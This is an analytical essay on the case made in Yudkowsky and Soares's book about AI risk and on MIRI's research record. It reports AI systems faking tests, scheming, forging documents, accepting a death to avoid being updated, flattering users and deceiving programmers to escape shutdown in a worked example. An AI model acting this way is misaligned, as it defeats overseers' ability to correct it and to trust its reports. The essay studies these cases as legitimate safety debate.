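By 2025 Yudkowsky had made the opacity of neural networks a main part of the case. Yascha Mounk, interviewing Soares, called the claim that AI is grown one of the book's key premises. MIRI told donors that the phrase "grown, not crafted" was entering public discussion. MIRI's *The AI Doc* (2026), a set of answers to questions about a documentary, notes that some AI experts in the film also describe models as grown.

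The argument has five steps:

1. Engineers write the training procedure and choose the network's design and data.
2. The procedure sets billions of weights, and no human chooses any of them.
3. Engineers therefore cannot read in the weights what the system will do or want, and they cannot type in a value such as honesty.
4. They can only reward behaviour they like and see what they get, which is sometimes a thing that nobody intended.
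5. A superintelligence made this way would have goals that its makers did not choose, and they would probably be very strange ones.

Hardly anyone who builds AI would dispute the first two steps. On the third, the authors answer the question *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* in the supplement with an emphatic "No." In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president, and later the UK Parliament, that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of opaque AI reasoning. Researchers at the top laboratories who study the insides of AI systems publicly contradicted this claim.

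The authors illustrate the fourth step with Grok 3, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which began calling itself "MechaHitler" on 8 July 2025. *What Good Does Knowledge of LLMs Do?*, another page of the supplement, explains why the cause matters. It would be bad if Grok's builders had done this on purpose, but bad in a different way if they were pushing Grok in some other direction and could not predict the result. A person who thinks of AI as an ordinary program will assume someone wrote the behaviour in, and will blame the wrong thing.

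The book cites "Sydney", the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which flew into a jealous rage after failing to break up a journalist's marriage. Collier replies that jealousy is neither alien nor incomprehensible, and that companies have since learned to prevent such behaviour. Overt hostility is extremely rare in ChatGPT. She agrees that the same methods may not work on much more capable systems, but thinks the book should have mentioned that they work on current ones.

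Her example shows the gap before the fifth step. Sydney and Grok are good evidence that developers can lose control of what they make, but not that the result will be strange, since Sydney acted like a jealous lover and Grok like an internet Nazi, and both are familiar. Opacity doesn't fill the gap either. If nobody can read an AI's goals, people should be uncertain whether those goals are bad, not confident of disaster. "Grown, not crafted" makes the authors' conclusion possible, but their case that it is likely depends on the analogy to evolution and the claim that most possible goals are bad for humans.

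### Whether readers learn of the earlier view

Readers of chapter 2 would benefit from a sentence or two saying that one of its authors spent years expecting, and trying to design, the crafted kind of AI. This would also show how hard the technology's path is to foresee, which is a point the authors want to make.

Nobody has reported finding those sentences. Collier credits Yudkowsky with admitting his mistake about neural networks, but says the book fails to explain why MIRI's old view is still relevant after so much has changed. Bouchard looked for an explanation of the switch and asked around, but had found none by the end of 2025. There may be one somewhere in the long supplement. The Fridman interview shows that Yudkowsky is willing to discuss the error when asked. Still, someone who reads only the book could easily think his warnings had been about grown AI alone from the start.

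### The conclusion that stayed put

Collier thinks the change in technology should have affected the argument more than it did. In 2006, she says, Yudkowsky assumed that people would craft AI. He expected it to be dangerous anyway, because its values would change suddenly and drastically as it improved itself into a superintelligence. Now he and Soares say that AI will have alien values because people grow it and cannot put ethics in by hand. How the systems are designed and trained and what progress requires have all changed, yet the authors "come to the exact same conclusions they always have".

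She adds that Soares, at least, still believed the older argument in 2022. If that argument is right, the danger comes from superintelligence itself, and the way people build today's systems is irrelevant. She wonders why, in that case, so much of the book is about how people build them.

Suspicion is reasonable when someone gives up a premise but keeps the conclusion. Suppose a man says a new restaurant will fail because its prices are too high. When he learns that they are low, he says it will fail because it can't cover the rent. He may be right, but he probably didn't base his opinion on the prices.

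Collier's history is a bit too simple, though. Yudkowsky warned about the danger of opaque networks in the 2008 chapter, before they became the dominant approach. He hoped someone would build a crafted AI, but he took seriously the possibility that they would build an opaque one.

Yudkowsky's conclusion has also changed. In 2008 the institute believed that a careful team could make a friendly superintelligence, and hoped to be that team. The authors now want governments to stop everyone from trying. Yudkowsky's estimate of the chance of disaster has risen from about 50% in the early 2010s, as he remembers it, to above 99%. He has kept only the belief that a superintelligence built without solving alignment would be a catastrophe.

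### MIRI's reply

Duncan Sabien, who works at MIRI, answered Collier's argument in the discussion under MIRI's fundraising post, stressing that he was giving one employee's understanding. He said Yudkowsky had always been fairly agnostic about how people would build AGI. Yudkowsky had guessed which methods would work, considered these hard calls, and got some wrong, but "none of that ever mattered to the larger picture". On Sabien's account, Yudkowsky was arguing that alignment is hard even for a machine built "out of nuts and bolts that you thoroughly understand", and deep learning "makes it worse" by taking away that understanding.

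Sabien compared this to an older dispute. People used to tell MIRI that any competent laboratory would keep a dangerous AI cut off from the internet, with a few trusted employees to pass messages. MIRI tried to show that a clever enough AI could escape even then. Companies now routinely connect their systems to the internet, and some people conclude that MIRI wrongly predicted how laboratories would behave. Sabien thinks they are confused, because MIRI granted its opponents the safest arrangement they could think of and argued that it would still fail.

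This is a good answer to the charge that the authors just swapped one reason for another. If a strong swimmer would drown in a river, a weak one would too. But the answer works only if the new case is worse in every respect that matters. Deep learning is worse in that nobody designs the result, but present systems also learn from an enormous quantity of human writing. Collier thinks this difference may count against MIRI, and Sabien says the supplement deals with it at length.

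Sabien's description of Yudkowsky as agnostic fits 2015 better than it fits the early years. In 2001 Yudkowsky brought his date for the Singularity forward by seventeen years, largely because he thought he had worked out how to build the AI himself, so he can't have regarded the design as an unimportant detail then.

Another participant objected that Sabien was defending a weaker claim than the book's. "It will be hard to make AI safe" is a reasonable claim about almost any design, but "everyone will die" is much more specific, and the participant thought that getting from one to the other would take facts about how real AI systems work. Sabien saw no conflict between the two claims, but the objection seems right at least about the degree of confidence, because an argument that applies to every possible AI can't be based on what is known about any particular one.

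### Which AI would have been less dangerous?

One way to test the reply is to ask what kind of AI would have made the authors less worried. If none would have, the facts about neural networks in chapter 2 don't affect their conclusion, and Collier is right.

Yudkowsky's answer in the 2008 chapter was a friendly AI that would improve itself repeatedly in ways that "precisely preserve a stable optimization target". Its designers would know its goal and have good reason to believe that the goal survived each rewrite. MIRI spent years on mathematics meant to make such a system possible. Sabien leaves room for the same answer by saying that the design doesn't matter "except insofar as some particular architecture might make reliable alignment possible at all". Even the book's thesis covers only a superintelligence built with something like current techniques.

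So the way the technology turned out did affect the authors' view. But Sabien concedes most of Collier's point by making this exception. If one design might make alignment possible and another makes it hopeless, it matters very much which one people build.

To illustrate with invented numbers, imagine someone in 2010 who thinks AI is equally likely to be transparent or opaque, and who puts the overall risk of disaster at 50%. If they think the risk with opaque AI is 90%, they must think the risk with transparent AI is 10%, because the two have to average 50%. Learning that AI will be opaque then raises their estimate from 50% to 90%, so a mistaken forecast about neural networks matters a great deal. If they instead think the risk is 90% for either kind, the forecast hardly matters, but their overall estimate should have been 90% from the start.

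Yudkowsky's move from about 50% to above 99% looks more like the first case. Deep learning arrived in between, but MIRI's research also failed and companies began to race each other, and he could reasonably blame those for part of the change. He can't easily say both that the type of AI was never important and that growing AI has made the situation much worse.

The supplement's "No" to whether experts understand the insides of AI should therefore keep being checked. If researchers learned to read a network's goals reliably from its weights, the third step of the argument would fail, and engineers would be closer to having the nuts and bolts that Sabien describes. Alignment would still be hard by Sabien's account, but the authors would be roughly back where Yudkowsky was in 2008, when he was very worried and still thought it worth trying.

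## MIRI's mathematical research and how the book accounts for it

From about 2013, MIRI's research was mainly mathematical. In its work on agent foundations, it looked for a theory of ideal agents that would hold whatever the agents were built from. In its 2014 agenda, reproduced in *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*, MIRI asked how to make an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, how to specify good goals formally, and how to ensure that the agent helps its programmers improve its design, since they will inevitably make mistakes in the first version.

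The programme's best-known result is logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published in 2016. Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner instantly knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, so it leaves no room for uncertainty about a sum the reasoner hasn't done yet. Real reasoners have this kind of uncertainty all the time. For example, a sensible person gives a 10% chance that some enormously distant digit of pi is a 7 until somebody works it out. Garrabrant and colleagues found an algorithm that gives odds on mathematical claims and improves them as it computes. It treats the odds as market prices and sets them so that no trader using an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. The mathematics is elegant, but the algorithm is far too slow for practical use.

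### The shutdown button

The corrigibility paper shows more clearly what the research was like and how it went wrong. An AI is "corrigible" if it cooperates with what its makers regard as a correction. Shutdown is the crudest correction. An AI that maximises a fixed score resists both shutdown and changes to its goal because either would lower its score.

Soares and colleagues wanted a scoring rule that would make an AI do five things:

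1. Shut down when somebody presses the button.
2. Leave people free to press it.
3. Avoid pressing the button itself or getting anyone else to.
4. Build the same obedience into any machine it creates.
5. Otherwise do its normal job.

The obvious rule rewards the AI either for doing its job or for shutting down, but the reward for shutting down is hard to set. Suppose the job is worth 10 points and the programmers have a 50% chance of pressing the button. The AI can cut that chance to 10% by diverting some work to deceiving them, which lowers the job's value to 9 points. If shutting down earns 5 points, the AI will deceive them, because it averages 8.6 points that way and 7.5 by being honest. Shutting down must earn at least 7.75 points to remove this incentive. If it earns more than 10.25, the AI gains by diverting the same amount of work to raise the chance of a press to 90%. The safe range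 between those two figures shrinks as the AI gets better at manipulation. If either kind of manipulation takes only a tenth of a point's worth of work, the range is 9.775 to 10.025.

Even a perfect setting would stop working once the AI's prospects changed. If a setback reduced the value of its job to 4 points, the AI would much prefer the 10 points for shutting down. Soares and colleagues therefore tried the correction from the coin example, which continually adjusts the points for shutting down to match what the AI expects to get by carrying on. Besides the problem with the coin, this correction completely fails the fourth requirement.

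Suppose the AI is writing software for heavy construction machinery, and making the machines obey a stop signal would lower its score by a hundredth of a point. Without the signal, any shutdown would be a disaster and would lose the AI a million points on the shutdown score. But the correction adds the million points back, because it is meant to make the AI equally happy whether or not it is shut down. So the AI leaves out the stop signal to keep the hundredth of a point, and nobody can stop the machines.

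Soares and colleagues also rejected simply adding penalties for deception, because an AI that still wants to deceive will look for methods the penalties don't cover. They compared such penalties to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread.

The paper raises the possibility that no simple combination of the two scores would work, but it doesn't prove that the problem is insoluble, and it calls the field "wide open, ripe for study". A stronger result came from outside MIRI. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves three theorems suggesting that agents which meet some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to get the button pressed or keep it from being pressed, even when they have to give something up to do so.

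### What MIRI was betting on

MIRI assumed that the theory had to come before the AI. Soares and colleagues wrote that people would need some understanding of corrigibility before they built generally intelligent systems, and that failing to produce it seemed "sufficient reason to give up on a project". Companies have since built very capable AI without any such theory, so capability didn't depend on it. Whether safety depends on it is still unknown, because nobody has had to control a superintelligence.

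MIRI also needed enough time to do the research. The paper says only that machines at or above the human level "may not exist for some time", which is too vague to be much of a forecast. A programme of basic mathematics makes most sense for people who expect to have decades, though someone who expected less time might also choose it if every alternative looked worse.

MIRI did some work on machine learning in these years, though critics sometimes say it ignored the field. In 2016 it published a second agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, in which Yudkowsky and three co-authors asked how to align far more capable versions of the learning programs of the day. The problems they described included how a learning system could detect that its training examples fit more than one goal, and how people could oversee a machine that knows more than they do.

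MIRI's next step is harder to defend. *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* announced that MIRI was exploring new research directions after its view of the strategic landscape changed. Soares later said the part that most excited him was an attempt to find practical foundations for alignable AI without relying on gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks by adjusting their weights. MIRI was looking for this alternative a year after AlphaGo, when it knew full well that gradient descent was winning.

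### How MIRI reported the outcome

MIRI said in its *2018 Update* (2018) that it would no longer publish research by default because it was worried about speeding up AI, so outsiders could not follow the new work. At the end of 2019, it reported "steady progress" but also disappointment at the concrete results.

A year later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He did not know whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the underlying theory. Part of the problem was that progress was too slow, given how soon AGI might arrive. Some staff left. MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million that year, including the cost of relocating people during the pandemic.

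Soares was writing about the project begun in 2017, not announcing the end of agent foundations. That older mathematical work continued on a smaller scale, and the same update praised two new frameworks for thinking about agents. MIRI gave no similar verdict on its 2014 agenda. Its leaders were no more impressed by anyone else's work, and said their next directions were unlikely to resemble those popular elsewhere.

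Yudkowsky made that second point at length in a discussion of "AGI interventions" published in November 2021. He was pessimistic about almost all alignment research, including work he admired, and said he had a few stupid ideas he could try in machine learning. One researcher replied angrily that MIRI's leaders had found they were making no progress and then declared that everyone else was faking it. The researcher later apologised for the tone and for being uncharitable. A more sympathetic reader compared Yudkowsky to someone who wants to cure ageing and keeps meeting people who say they share that goal but then propose radiotherapy for cancer.

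The "death with dignity" post followed in April 2022. Kraus quotes its opening claim that "humanity isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard". Less than two years earlier, the failure being described was that of one MIRI project, but this post described a failure by all of humanity. Yudkowsky may well have been right about both, but the later statement is less useful for assessing MIRI because it leaves out what MIRI got wrong. MIRI has since turned to warning the public, and its website now admits that "our efforts failed to prevent the current emergency", meaning the race to superintelligence.

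### What the book says about it

In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares call the corrigibility problem one of the deep obstacles to alignment that they "didn't have space to address" in the printed book.

They give it a long and quite readable page online. They say that MIRI ran workshops with mathematicians, including an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, "but nobody came up with a really good idea". They acknowledge that the world has put far less effort into the problem than into string theory. They argue that if AI had a natural form that let people correct its mistakes, they would expect to find a simple version of it in toy models, but they found problems everywhere they looked. They think real-world complications won't make the problem any easier.

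So the supplement presents the failure as evidence that alignment is hard, and hardly at all as a bet that MIRI lost. The authors' regrets there are about presentation. They wish they had called the problem something like the "preference-learning problem", because talk of shutdown buttons misled people. The page does not mention the project that "largely failed" in 2020 or Soares's three possible explanations.

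An earlier draft apparently went further. The LessWrong post *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* recalls a deleted sentence saying roughly that the intuitions gained from this work were "the real reason for our particularly strong confidence in this problem being hard". The post's writer thinks the passage belonged in the book itself, followed by an admission that such confidence looks pretty weird and that nobody needs to share it to think building superintelligence now would be reckless.

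That would have been better. If the deleted sentence was accurate, the authors ask readers to accept a level of confidence whose main source the printed book doesn't explain. The book uses evolution and space probes as examples, but the authors were relying at least partly on years of failed scoring rules. A publisher might understandably not want a chapter on scoring rules, but a paragraph would have been enough.

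### A wrong bet?

The simplest criticism is that MIRI studied the wrong kind of machine. A programmer with decades of experience around machine learning thought its papers were reminiscent of Cyc, an attempt to build AI from hand-written logical facts. Another reader pointed out that Yudkowsky had criticised Cyc for years, and said that hoping for an elegant mathematical theory of intelligence might also be a mistake, but a different one. The programmer accepted the correction.

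A better version of the criticism is that Soares and colleagues considered only agents that maximise the expected value of a single score. The usual argument for this assumption is that an agent with less orderly preferences can lose money through a series of trades that it makes willingly. A commenter on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* replied that this model is a poor description of humans, states, companies and language models. If so, the paper shows only that one idealised kind of mind is hard to correct.

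One of the post's defenders answered that the theory is still the best available and has worked well in economics and game theory. That isn't enough, since the best available theory can still be a poor one. Another commenter cited classical learning theory, which gave people reason to fear that very large neural networks would memorise their training examples and fail on new ones. In practice, large networks handle new examples very well. Real-world complications made that problem easier, and the supplement's authors say they don't expect the same to happen with their own problem.

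Defenders say the research was never a guess about how people would build AI. This is largely true of the corrigibility paper, which says its framework would quite likely "look nothing like" the one people eventually use. The supplement compares the button puzzle to a textbook exercise about a perfect sphere rolling down a smooth slope, since someone who can't solve the exercise won't do better with a real boulder. The defence is much weaker for the 2017 project, which depended on finding an alternative to gradient descent.

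But the caveat also weakens the supplement's lesson, because if the framework was probably wrong, it may have caused the failures inside it. The authors were appropriately tentative about this in 2015, when the same results made the field look ready for study.

Some defenders add that the research was always a long shot. A current MIRI employee, giving a personal opinion, says agent foundations was a "slam dunk" at the time because so many later discussions of agency build on it. The employee also says a big research push in 2020 and 2021 was the right bet even though it produced essentially nothing. Another defender argues that because the plan began with mathematics, its failure wasted less than spending money and computing power on systems nobody understood would have.

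These are reasonable defences of MIRI's choices, but the authors can't say both that the research was a long shot and that its failure is strong evidence that the problem is hard. To use invented numbers, suppose someone thinks corrigibility is equally likely to be feasible or practically hopeless. If MIRI had a 20% chance of finding a solution to a feasible problem, its failure raises the probability of "hopeless" from 50% to about 56%. If it had a 90% chance, its failure raises that probability to about 91%.

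They could answer that they learned from how each attempt failed, not only from the lack of success. Meeting the same obstacle in several different approaches would have taught them more about the problem than running out of time. Thornley's theorems support this answer because they suggest that the obstacle is real for a fairly broad class of agents. The theorems also show where to look for a way around it. Thornley has proposed agents that have no preference between being shut down earlier and later, which violates one of the usual conditions.

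Several people close to the programme are less impressed by it. One contributor, whose result MIRI used in a paper on cooperation between programs, calls agent foundations "an extremely fun field of math/philosophy" but now thinks it has little connection to the AI that companies are developing. A researcher whom MIRI once supported credits it with important progress, but says it paid too little attention to earlier research and is overconfident in its extreme pessimism.

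### Evidence that could settle it

One test, suggested by the construction example, is whether a trained AI that writes software or sets up other AI agents keeps them easy to stop, even when this takes a little longer. If ordinary training teaches this habit and the habit persists as systems become more capable, the difficulties in the paper probably come from its idealised agents. MIRI was studying the right thing if the habit keeps breaking in the ways the mathematics predicts and each patch creates a new loophole.

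The amount of corrigibility training that AIs need would also be informative. A commenter on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* guessed that each doubling in the length of task an AI can do might require twice as much corrigibility training, but only 1.5 times as much training overall. After ten doublings, corrigibility's share of the training would be about 18 times larger. A company that started with a 0.1% share could easily manage this, while one that started at 3% would need to devote more than half its training to corrigibility. Companies could measure the trend long before anyone builds a superintelligence, although a good trend wouldn't disprove a theory about superintelligence.

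Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, has proposed a more direct experiment. In the 2015 paper the trouble came from combining obedience with another goal, so Harms would make corrigibility the AI's only goal. An AI that was nearly corrigible might then help its makers fix the remaining flaws. Harms wouldn't risk the world on this approach, and doesn't know whether the AI's tendency towards corrigibility would be stronger than its tendency to keep power. But Harms also doesn't see why Yudkowsky and Soares are so sure that it wouldn't be. Wilbin reports, in notes to an October 2025 interview with Harms, that essentially nobody has tested the idea and that there are no benchmarks or training runs for it.

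Of the three explanations Soares gave in 2020, only the inherent difficulty of the subject supports the lesson in the supplement. Flawed theory would support the critics, and poor execution would be little evidence about alignment either way. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* includes the complaint that, for some research areas, nobody outside MIRI really knows what it tried or why that failed. MIRI could help people choose between the explanations by publishing the abandoned work, though it might reasonably worry that an idea that failed to make AI safe could still help make it more capable.

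## The claim that alignment is hard and the evidence offered for it

An AI needs to accept correction only if its makers can't be sure of getting its goals right the first time. MIRI's leaders doubted that anyone could be sure, for reasons they had given well before the shutdown-button paper. They claimed that human values are too complicated to write down, that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to seek power, and that training an AI towards a goal does not reliably give it that goal. The argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book could still hold if they were wrong about dates, takeoff and neural networks, but it depends on most of these claims being true.

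### The claims and their dates

Yudkowsky made the first claim in a 2007 essay, *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. In its thought experiment, your mother is inside a burning building and you have a device that grants wishes literally. You wish for her to be further from the centre of the building, and the device throws her out. You also wanted her alive and unburned, and many other things you didn't mention. Yudkowsky wrote that a full list of such judgements would be finite but long, and that nobody could reduce it to happiness or reproductive success. In 2009 he added that leaving out a single item could ruin the result. His example was an AI with every human value except boredom, which might fill the future with one perfect experience, repeated for ever.

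By 2013 the complexity of value was one of five theses from which Yudkowsky derived a "large bounded extra difficulty of Friendliness". He meant that building a safe AI would be much harder than building just any AI, but that there was a limit to how much harder.

People usually call the second claim "instrumental convergence". Someone who wants to cure cancer and someone who wants to corner the market in paperclips would both do better with more money, more computers and nobody able to stop them. Stephen Omohundro made the argument in 2008. In a chapter on global risk published the same year, Yudkowsky wrote that an AI could destroy people without hating them, since it could use their atoms for something else. MIRI's technical agenda describes a hypothetical AI that tries to cure cancer by stealing resources and kidnapping test subjects.

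In the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky supported the third claim with a story, which he warned might be apocryphal, about a neural network that the US Army trained to spot camouflaged tanks. It did well on the researchers' photographs but no better than chance on new ones. The photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and those without on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. MIRI's 2014 agenda, reissued in 2017, instead used the example from evolution that people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction do not suddenly decide that contraceptives are abhorrent.

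### The claims in the book

Chapter 4 of the book focuses on the third claim, and its main example is now evolution instead of the tanks. The first claim remains as part of the third. The authors say that much of the alignment problem lies in making AIs want "the exact, complicated things that humans want". This still assumes that those things are complicated, but no longer that a programmer has to list them.

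The authors make the second claim over two chapters. In chapter 3, they argue that tenacity is more "a property of moves that win" than a trait of some minds, so any training that rewards winning will tend to produce it. In chapter 5, they consider whether a superintelligence might keep people as workers, trading partners or pets, or leave them alone. They answer each time that it could get more of what it wants by using the resources differently, and add that humans left alone might build a rival. In the supplement's *Resources for Chapter 5*, they sum this up by saying that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem.

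The authors also still use the missing-boredom example. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page of the supplement, they imagine a superintelligence with nearly all human values but no preference for novelty, and say the outcome wouldn't necessarily be good. They also warn that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time isn't 95% nice, because it might have many different reasons for acting that way.

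The tone has changed most in chapter 10. The difficulty, described as "bounded" in 2013, is now described as "not surmountable with anything like humanity's current level of knowledge and skill". Both statements can be true, but the newer one reads as a reason to stop rather than to fund research. Kraus thinks the chapter's comparisons with other kinds of engineering can't support that much confidence. The authors admit in the supplement that some comparisons make alignment look easier, but point out that nuclear weapons don't copy themselves, improve themselves or outthink anybody. Kraus replies that the predecessors of nuclear weapons were lethal explosives, while those of superintelligence have so far been fairly harmless chat assistants.

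Kraus also thinks people might use AI to do the alignment research, and calls it rather bold of the authors to claim that humans "simply can't tell" which proposed solutions are right. The claim is odd because they have spent years telling other researchers that their proposals won't work. They could answer that bad plans are easier to spot than good ones, which is often true, but that would still mean humans can tell some of the time.

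### What MIRI expected machines to understand

Critics often make a simple argument against the first claim: Yudkowsky said an AI would be unable to understand what people value, ChatGPT understands it well, and so he was wrong. Matthew Barnett, who later co-wrote *Unfalsifiable Stories of Doom*, made a more careful argument in a 2023 post, *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. He begins by asking readers not to mistake his argument for the simple one, because MIRI never thought that AIs would fail to understand human values.

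Barnett places a third achievement, which MIRI called value identification, between understanding what people value and caring about it. It means producing something that people can consult and that will tell them how good any outcome is. A burglar understands that you want to keep your television but doesn't care, and that understanding doesn't give you value identification, because the burglar can lie or say nothing.

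Barnett argues that MIRI expected that value identification would be hard in its own right. In a 2016 paper, Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, he retold the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room, and called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go. The first problem he named was that Mickey's instructions left out other things Mickey cared about.

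GPT-4 mostly does what people mean, and when asked whether an outcome is good, it gives roughly the answer an ordinary person would. Barnett suggests that engineers could soon use such a model to specify human values well enough to serve as a machine's goal. This would remove one of two difficulties, though engineers would still have to make the machine care about the goal. Barnett therefore thinks MIRI should now consider alignment easier than it did before.

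Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he had "never since 1996" thought a superintelligence would struggle to predict what a human would approve of. He said he had always distinguished this from shaping what an AI prefers, which he considered the hard part. The 1996 date applies only to his view on prediction, because by his own account he did not grasp how hard shaping preferences was until about 2003. He described the wish-granting device as the first step in a longer argument that wishes are complicated, and that a complicated target is harder to get into an AI's preferences than a simple one, even if the AI can describe it perfectly.

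One participant argued on Barnett's behalf that the target is no longer complicated, since "ask GPT what's good" is a very short instruction. A defender of MIRI objected that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is also short, and nobody thinks that would solve anything. Others called the comparison unfair, because a stranger on the phone is slow and knows nothing about the situation, while a language model inside the AI would share its knowledge and keep up with it. They were right that the model would be more convenient to consult, but an AI with other goals could ignore it as easily as it could ignore the stranger.

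Rob Bensinger, then at MIRI, argued that training an AI to care about people should be harder than training it to understand the world. In his account, reality "bites back" at false beliefs. A reasoning flaw that makes an AI worse at biology will probably make it worse at economics too, so training on almost any subject tends to correct it. No similar pressure corrects an AI that is good at astrophysics and indifferent to people. A critic replied that training penalises whatever the trainers choose to penalise, so if half the examples reward decent behaviour, the AI is penalised as much for bad behaviour as for a false belief.

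Bensinger's answer to that is the best argument in the thread. Suppose engineers want an AI to make as much diamond as possible, but it ends up wanting to calculate digits of pi. If it also believes that making diamonds will get it what it wants, it will make them as diligently as the intended AI would, and the two will get the same score on any measure of behaviour. This shows that the wrong goal could survive training, but not that it is likely to. The critic was not persuaded.

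Bensinger conceded that neither he nor Yudkowsky had predicted that AI would be as good with language as GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early, before it could match humans at science in general. He said this had changed some of their models of AI, but denied that it should make them more hopeful about alignment, because their belief that alignment is hard had never been based on machines being bad at language.

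A critic thought Yudkowsky had expected AIs to grasp human concepts only after reaching superintelligence or very slightly before. The critic cited a 2010 exchange in which a commenter wrote that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English", and Yudkowsky answered, "Well said." In context, though, the commenter was discussing how soon one ability would follow the other, and drew a comparison with chess, where computers took a few decades to get from making legal moves to beating grandmasters. The exchange is therefore evidence about timing, on which Bensinger had already conceded, and not about why alignment would be hard.

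The older texts partly support each side. MIRI's 2014 agenda states that an AI clever enough to work out what its makers intended must also be built to pursue those goals. That settles the question of understanding in MIRI's favour. The same passage calls it "implausible if not impossible" to write out people's full intentions for a machine, even for simple tasks, and proposes that AI learn them from data, much as it learns to recognise cats. In the 2017 talk, Soares said the critical work was mostly in designing this learning process and in connecting the result properly to the rest of the AI. So MIRI did treat specifying values as a separate problem, as Barnett says, and it also outlined the kind of solution that language models have partly supplied.

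The meaning of the slogan "the genie knows but doesn't care" has shifted a little. It comes from an older essay by Bensinger, in which the programmers write down a goal before the AI is clever enough to understand what they mean. The AI later understands them perfectly but sticks to what they wrote. It cares a great deal about the goal it received, but that goal was the wrong one. MIRI's defenders now use the slogan mainly to describe a different problem, that nobody can reliably give an AI any chosen goal.

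The old story depended on an AI being given its goal first and gaining understanding later. Language models reversed that order. Engineers can now train a system that already has a decent idea of what "helpful" means, which is good news for alignment. Yudkowsky granted in the thread that this was "a small update in favor of alignment success", but said the opacity of deep learning was a "huge update" the other way. He would rather give an AI values such as having a low impact, which he thinks people don't have and the training text therefore doesn't teach. Another participant pointed out that people write about such things all the time. Calling the first update "small" seems a bit grudging, given how long MIRI used stories about flooded rooms and wishes taken literally to explain the problem to outsiders.

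### Sydney, o1 and the other cases

The printed book offers a few observations of real AI systems, including Sydney's behaviour, o1's restarted server, AIs that fail to understand sentences without punctuation (p. 41), and "SolidGoldMagikarp" (pp. 69–70), a string of letters that made some older OpenAI models talk nonsense. The supplement's longest list of such cases is on the page *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* The authors say there that the cases "look just like" what a theory of alien drives predicts, and unlike what one would expect if it were easy to make AIs nice. A reader can ask of each case whether anyone holding their theory would have predicted it, and whether other people would have too.

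The o1 case fits chapter 3 well. But engineers have told stories for decades about programs that exploit a fault in their own test, so people could have expected it without MIRI's theory. A good human security tester might also have started the server. The episode shows that o1 was persistent, but it is little evidence about whether o1 had strange goals.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on hard programming problems by faking the tests. One user reported that it apologised when caught, then cheated again somewhere harder to spot. The book's theory can explain this, but so can the ordinary principle that people game the measures they are rewarded on, as when a call centre hangs up on customers to keep its calls short. If training rewarded Claude for passing tests, then Claude did roughly what it was trained to do. That is closer to the 2007 example of a wish granted literally than to the argument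 of chapter 4, that an AI ends up with goals unlike the ones its trainers rewarded.

The best prediction in the record concerns self-preservation. MIRI's 2015 paper explained why an AI would resist changes to its goals. An early version of Claude Opus 4 later schemed, faked legal documents and left itself secret notes. In a hypothetical scenario Anthropic constructed, nine out of ten models were willing to let a person die, or acted as if they were, to avoid being updated. Most people who expected AI to remain a tool did not predict anything like this, so the authors deserve credit for the prediction.

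How much credit the prediction deserves depends on why the models behaved as they did. Anthropic found that the final Opus 4 rarely took extreme measures and that they were hard to elicit. They tended to occur when the model had no ethical way to preserve itself and its instructions told it to consider the long-term consequences for its goals. *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* describes a similar test, in which an AI running a trading company could profit from inside information. The rate of misconduct was nearly 0% when the instructions strongly discouraged the trade and nearly 100% when they strongly encouraged it. This suggests that the AI was guessing what its employers wanted, which is a much easier problem than an AI with secret aims of its own, though it is less reassuring if nobody thinks to write the instruction.

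Training on users' approval would be expected to make ChatGPT flatter people and encourage their delusions, and critics of social media had complained about the same effect for years. The authors are more interested in the fact that ChatGPT, when asked in the abstract, says that encouraging a psychotic person is harmful, but then does so in a long conversation. They call this early evidence that an AI can know what friendliness is without acting on it, which gives an actual example of the claim Yudkowsky defended against Barnett. They also allow for a more mundane explanation, that ChatGPT has trouble accessing what it knows six hours into a conversation.

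Hardly anyone would have predicted the specific ways Sydney and Grok misbehaved. Barnett and colleagues extend Collier's point about Sydney to the supplement's six main cases. They argue that blackmail, cheating, flattery and antisemitism are all things humans do, so these cases support a theory of "human drives" better than one of alien drives. S.K., who answered their essay point by point on LessWrong, replies that human drives would be bad enough, since aligning an AI that had them might be no easier than it would have been to keep the Germans from embracing Nazism. S.K. adds that Grok misbehaved without a hostile user tricking it. An employee at xAI had apparently told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could support them, and almost no ordinary person given that instruction would start calling himself Hitler.

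The supplement's more minor examples, which Barnett and colleagues don't discuss, are better evidence of something alien. When language models talk to each other at length, they can drift into strange gibberish. GPT-5 writes tortured prose that other models rate as delightful. This resembles the sucralose example, because training meant to produce good writing produced a preference for something else. Claude 3.5 Sonnet repeatedly walled Minecraft players into a small box to protect them, much as the device in the 2007 essay might have done. None of these behaviors is dangerous, but a person asked to edit prose or protect someone wouldn't behave this way.

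### A theory that permits good and bad behaviour

Barnett and colleagues' more basic objection is that Yudkowsky and Soares present no theory anyone could test before it is too late. They count roughly 800 words of dialogue between two aliens in the chapter on misalignment, and over 1,400 words about an imaginary company that trains an AI called Mink, but effectively no research on real systems. They ask for a theory that also makes predictions about earlier systems, rather than for a hostile superintelligence, so that people can check the theory while they are still alive.

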